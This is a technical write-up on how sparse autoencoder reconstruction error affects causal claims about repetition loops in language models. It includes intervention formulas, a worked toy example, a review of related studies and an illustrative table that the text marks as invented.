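Steering may still be the most practical source of training examples when natural loops are very rare. The early LFM2.5-2.6B looped on about a tenth of hard prompts, and Liquid AI needed about an hour on eight GPUs to collect its training examples. A model that loops on one answer in 1,000 would have to write about 100 times as many answers to produce the same number of loops. A program can make loops with very little computation by copying sentences, but Mahaut and Franzon found that spontaneous loops and loops prompted by copied text rely on partly different attention heads. Training on copied loops might therefore do less to prevent spontaneous ones.

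No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Qwen Team's training results by early December 2026. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs in the same kind of group training, but to give each token its own advantage. It compares the latents active at a token with those active in correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and gives more credit to tokens that resemble the correct answers. This improved average scores by up to 6.63 percent on mathematics and 5.57 percent on programming, but the method does not steer the model or target loops.

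## What reconstruction error does to the causal claims

An SAE reconstructs only part of each activation, and the part it misses may also affect whether the model loops. If turning a latent down stops a loop, the latent may have been sustaining it, or the loop may have stopped because the intervention also removed the missing part. If the loop continues, the missing part may be sustaining it.

### Three ways to intervene

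The activation h is the sum of the rebuilt part ĥ and the error term e. To change latent i from its activation fᵢ to a chosen value v, a researcher can pass the edited reconstruction on to the next layer. This also deletes the error:

h′ = ĥ + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ = h + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ − e

Adding the error e back gives the usual clamping formula, h′ = h + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ, which makes only the intended change. The steering formula, h′ = h + α dᵢ, contains neither fᵢ nor e.

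In the earlier example, h = (2, 1, 0.2) has the rebuilt part (2, 1, 0) and the error (0, 0, 0.2). The suspected repetition latent is latent 2, with direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 1. Suppose the later layers give the token that continues the loop a lead of h₂ + 5h₃ − 0.5 points over the highest-scoring other token, where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third entries of h. Under greedy decoding, the loop continues while this lead is positive. Latent 2 and the error each contribute 1 point to it.

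| Intervention | Vector passed on | Lead of the loop token |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0.2) | 1.5 |
| Reconstruction without any edit | (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction with latent 2 set to 0 | (2, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| Latent 2 set to 0, error kept | (2, 0, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Direction of latent 2 added with α = −1 | (2, 0, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Direction of latent 2 added with α = −2 | (2, −1, 0.2) | −0.5 |
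| Direction of latent 2 added with α = 2 | (2, 3, 0.2) | 3.5 |

Passing on the edited reconstruction stops the loop, but half of the drop in the lead comes from deleting the reconstruction error. The unedited reconstruction is the right baseline because it also deletes the error but leaves latent 2 unchanged. Passing on a reconstruction also changes activations at tokens where latent 2 is inactive, for example from (2, 0, 0.2) to (2, 0, 0).

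If the reconstruction error is kept, setting latent 2 to zero doesn't stop the loop, because the error still supports it. Subtracting twice the latent's direction does stop the loop, but only by pushing the second entry below zero, which cancels the error's contribution. So negative steering can stop a loop that the latent was only partly sustaining.

A Top-k rule can move a latent's own contribution into the error. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only latent 1, so the rebuilt part is (2, 0, 0) and the error is (0, 1, 0.2). Latent 2's activation is now zero, so clamping it to zero changes nothing, although its direction still contributes 1 point to the lead.

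Poor reconstruction can't explain the amplification results of either central study, because both used the additive formula, which leaves the error in place. Only their code would show whether Yao and colleagues also kept the error when they suppressed latents.

Even additive steering doesn't show that the model uses the latent. In the example, the later layers respond to the direction (0, 1, 5), which is almost perpendicular to latent 2's direction (79 degrees away). Adding latent 2's direction with a coefficient of 10 still raises the lead by 10 points. The experiment would therefore succeed even though the model responds mainly to something the SAE fails to reconstruct.

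Steering can also make the SAE's description of the activation less accurate. With α = 2, latent 4 becomes active as a side effect, so the SAE reconstructs (2, 3, 0.2) as (2, 3.68, −0.91). The length of the error grows from 0.2 to 1.3. Researchers who read latents in a steered model should check the reconstruction error there too.

### What each causal claim needs

The easiest claim to support is that amplifying a latent's direction causes loops. Supporting it requires additive steering at several strengths and a comparison with other directions of the same length, because strong steering can cause loops whatever the direction. Reconstruction error hardly matters here, since adding the vector has the same effect on the model however well the SAE reconstructs the rest of the activation.

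To show that a latent takes part in natural loops, a researcher has to find it active in loops that began without steering. Removing its contribution while keeping the error should then make such loops rarer, and should do so more than removing other latents with similar activations. If the intervention also deletes the error, the researcher may attribute the error's effect to the latent. If the error is kept and also carries repetition information, the loop may continue after the latent is clamped, making the latent look irrelevant. In the example, clamping lowers the lead from 1.5 to 0.5 but the loop continues, so it is worth measuring the lead as well as counting loops.

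To call a latent the *main* cause of loops, we need to show that removing it prevents most natural loops and that the other parts of the activation, including the error, contribute less. Latent 2 fails this test because the error contributes just as much. However large a latent's own effect is, we can't rank the causes of a loop without also measuring the error's contribution.

A main cause should also matter in most loops, and removing it should do more than damage the model generally. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties for six tasks, including addition and science questions. Removing the set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks found for a task usually hurt that task more than removing a random set of the same size. But removing the set found for a different task often did nearly as much damage, with an average difference of only 0.7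 percentage points for one method of finding the sets and 5.4 points for another.

Sets of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B were much more specific to their tasks, but the latents in each set varied widely from one example to the next. Repetition latents could vary in the same way. A latent might be important in a loop of names and do nothing in a loop of code, so averaging its effect over many loops could make it look like a weak cause of repetition in general when it is a strong cause of a few loops.

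### What SAEs miss

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced this result but found that much of the gap came from the choice of random directions.

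Gurnee sampled his directions uniformly, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two real activations from other text, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. These directions affected the output more than Gurnee's did, and the reconstructions generally had a similar effect to them. The two effects were nearly the same in layer 6, but how they compared varied considerably between layers.

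The choice of control also matters for amplification. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions of latents that were inactive in the text, which is what a search that amplifies every latent does at most tokens. These directions always changed the output more than random directions drawn uniformly. Their effect was larger than that of the more realistic random vectors for some SAEs and smaller for others. If amplifying a latent causes more loops than adding uniformly drawn directions, the reason may therefore only be that the model is more sensitive to the directions in which its activations normally vary.

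*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions mostly behaved like real activations, although the model responded slightly less to changes towards a reconstruction than to changes towards the original activation.

These results make the error look less strange, but it still isn't negligible. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites research in which reconstruction errors reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power. It adds that nobody has adequately measured how the errors affect generated text. Such measurements are needed to support claims about loops.

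Part of the error can also be predicted from the original activation, which would be impossible if the SAE missed only random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* for the two SAE collections that Yao and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the SAE, a linear formula explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error vector, and a similar formula explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in its squared length.

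Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error includes concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet, while the remainder seems to contain fewer of them. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got larger, so training a larger SAE may not remove it. Leaving out either part harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

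A repetition signal that the SAE hasn't learned would probably be in the linearly predictable part of the error. The classifiers that Duan and colleagues used to detect loops could help find it. Training one classifier on the SAE's reconstruction and another on the error would show where the information is. If the classifier trained on the error succeeds, clamping latents can't remove all the information about the loop. Testing whether the model uses what remains requires an intervention on the error.

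### Errors in circuit studies

Researchers who trace circuits through a model often include each layer's error as a separate part, called an error node, to measure its influence. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary study of Gemma-2-2B, did this for sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. It scored performance on a scale from 0, for a model with every part set to its average value, to 1, for the full model.

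Replacing the residual-stream error nodes with their averages, except in the last two layers, reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important latents around layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error's influence therefore seems to pass through latents in later layers. The study suggests that the error in earlier layers may hold intermediate steps from which the model computes these latents. Alternatively, replacing the errors may produce unusual activations that the later layers can't process properly.

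A repetition latent might also depend on a signal that the SAEs in earlier layers miss. Clamping the latent could then stop loops, and it would be correct to claim that the latent takes part in them, but researchers would still have to look for the loops' origin in the error terms of earlier layers. They could test this with a restoration experiment, in which they replace the errors in the earlier layers with their averages, check that loops become rarer, and then restore only the repetition latent to its original value. If the loops return, the latent carries much of the errors' influence.

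Errors also change when the SAE switches between latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single latents to zero in small Pythia models. This changed which latents were active in the next layer's Top-k SAE in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations, on average.

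Most of these changes are larger than the change in the signal behind them. A latent just below the Top-k cutoff has an activation of zero, and a tiny increase in its score can make its activation jump to the cutoff. The model's own activation h has hardly changed, so the error e has to jump in the opposite direction to keep ĥ + e equal to h. Li also found that the latents that switched on or off implied a larger change in the model's activation than the one that occurred.

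*Qwen-Scope* also uses Top-k SAEs, which could partly explain why its repetition latent jumps near the start of a loop. The signal may have been growing in the reconstruction error for some time before the latent crossed the Top-k cutoff. If so, the jump would be weak evidence of when the model began to represent the repetition.

### Why loops may be hard to reconstruct

In the main text of their paper, Yao and colleagues don't give the reconstruction error for either looping or ordinary text. *Qwen-Scope* gives no error figures in its account of training the SAEs.

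Reconstruction error on ordinary text wouldn't show how well an SAE reconstructs loops, because loops are too rare to noticeably affect the average. Suppose an SAE leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained in normal text and 60 percent in loops, and one token in 10,000 belongs to a loop. The loops would raise the overall figure by less than 0.005 percentage points. For the same reason, training puts little pressure on an SAE to reconstruct loops well.

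The errors may also be more consistent in a loop than in normal text. If the internal state barely changes between repetitions, as Duan and colleagues found, the SAE will usually make nearly the same error each time. If that error contains something that supports the loop, it will be present in every cycle. But a state that changes so little might also be simple to describe with a few latents, which would keep the error small. Only measurement can show whether loops have larger errors than other text.

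Very long word loops can produce activations unlike those of ordinary words. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the way models treat the first token of a text. Later tokens give the first one an unusually large share of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink. In Llama-2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in an early layer respond by making its activation vector extremely long.

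When the same word recurs many times, the text before it has less and less influence on the first attention layer. The layer's output at the latest copy approaches what it would be if the word stood alone at the start of a text. The neurons that respond to the first token then respond to the repeated word too, and the vector becomes extremely long in both places. Switching off these neurons reduced the vector's length at both the first token and the repeated ones.

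The effect needs a very long loop. Yona and colleagues report the following numbers of repeats:

| Model | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 450 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 |

Some words, including "dust" and "bit", didn't produce the effect in Llama-2. The long vectors disrupt the model so that it drifts away from the repeated word and writes unrelated text, so they don't explain why models keep looping. A few dozen copies of "period" are probably too few to matter, but a word loop thousands of tokens long could be affected.

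This could be a problem for *Qwen-Scope* because the Qwen Team removed activations with extremely large norms from the SAEs' training data to make training more stable. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. If long word loops produce similar outliers in these models, the SAEs have to reconstruct a kind of activation they weren't trained on. Yona and colleagues didn't study Qwen models, so the first step would be to plot the activation norm over the course of a Qwen3 loop.

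### SAEs from an earlier version of the model

The Qwen Team's Qwen3 SAEs may also fit poorly because they were trained on base models, whose weights then changed during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team released SAEs for seven models, and only those for Qwen3.5-27B were trained on the instruction-tuned version. This was less of a problem for Yao and colleagues, who used existing SAEs made for each of their three models.

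In an online comment, Taras Kutsyk mentions earlier work suggesting that SAEs did not transfer to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. This is weak evidence about Qwen3, because it concerns a different model and the comment gives no figures. Measuring reconstruction error on the same text for the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen3 model would be much more informative.

The mismatch between the base model's autoencoder and the further-trained model matters less for producing loops than for explaining them. A decoder direction from the base model is still useful for training if adding it makes the further-trained model loop, which a researcher can see from the output. But to claim that the latent takes part in natural loops, a researcher has to trust its activations in the further-trained model. The encoder might respond to a change from fine-tuning, or miss a repetition signal whose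 direction has shifted slightly.

### Checks on looping text

Measuring the reconstruction error separately for each cycle of a loop would show whether the SAE gets worse as the loop goes on. The share of variance that it leaves unexplained in cycle c is

U(c) = Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

where both sums run over the tokens in that cycle, across many loops, and h̄ is the average activation in ordinary text. An average taken from the loop itself would be misleading, because in a word loop all the activations may be nearly equal, which makes the denominator close to zero. The comparison also needs ordinary text at the same positions. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because earlier research had found them easier to reconstruct, and loops usually come later.

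The next check measures how much the reconstruction alone changes the output. The researcher gives the model an existing loop, replaces h with ĥ at one layer without editing any latent, and compares the next-token probabilities P and Q before and after. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

A small divergence can have a large effect on a loop. Suppose the reconstruction lowers the probability of each loop token from 0.98 to 0.90. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is only about 0.05. But the chance of sampling a 20-token unit once more falls from 67 to 12 percent. The researcher should therefore also let the model write its own text with the error removed and count how often it loops.

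Subtracting the error e from h gives the unedited reconstruction. A milder version replaces e with its average over ordinary text, as in the circuit study of Gemma-2-2B. If both versions reduce loops by the same amount, the reduction probably comes from removing information specific to the loop, not from removing a constant part of e that the model always needs.

Each removal needs a control of the same size. This can be a random vector of length ‖e‖ for the error and fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ for the latent. Following Lee and Heimersheim, these vectors should be differences between real activations from other text. Clamping another latent that is about as active in the same loops also helps.

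The following **invented** results are for prompts on which the model often loops without steering.

| Change at one layer | Vector passed on | Responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | h | 40% |
| Error removed | h − e | 22% |
| Random vector of the same length as the error added | h + random | 37% |
| Repetition latent set to 0, error kept | h − fᵢdᵢ | 31% |
| Equally active latent set to 0, error kept | h − fⱼdⱼ | 39% |
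| Repetition latent set to 0, error removed | h − fᵢdᵢ − e | 12% |

In this example, the latent contributes to natural loops, because clamping it lowers the rate by 9 percentage points, compared with only 1 for the other latent. It isn't the main cause, since removing the error has twice the effect. A study that passed on the edited reconstruction and compared it only with the unmodified model would find a 28-point drop and attribute all of it to the latent.

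A second SAE is a useful check here too, but a larger one from the same collection is a weak test. Engels and colleagues found that the tokens larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones smaller SAEs reconstruct poorly, so two SAEs could give the same result because both miss the same signal. An SAE trained on text with many added loops, or on the version of the model that is looping, would be a more independent check.

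A researcher could also compare the existing Qwen3-8B SAEs with 50 and 100 active latents. They would match latents with similar decoder directions and clamp each to zero, keeping the reconstruction error. If clamping stops more loops in the SAE with 100 active latents, the one with 50 probably left part of the repetition signal in its error.
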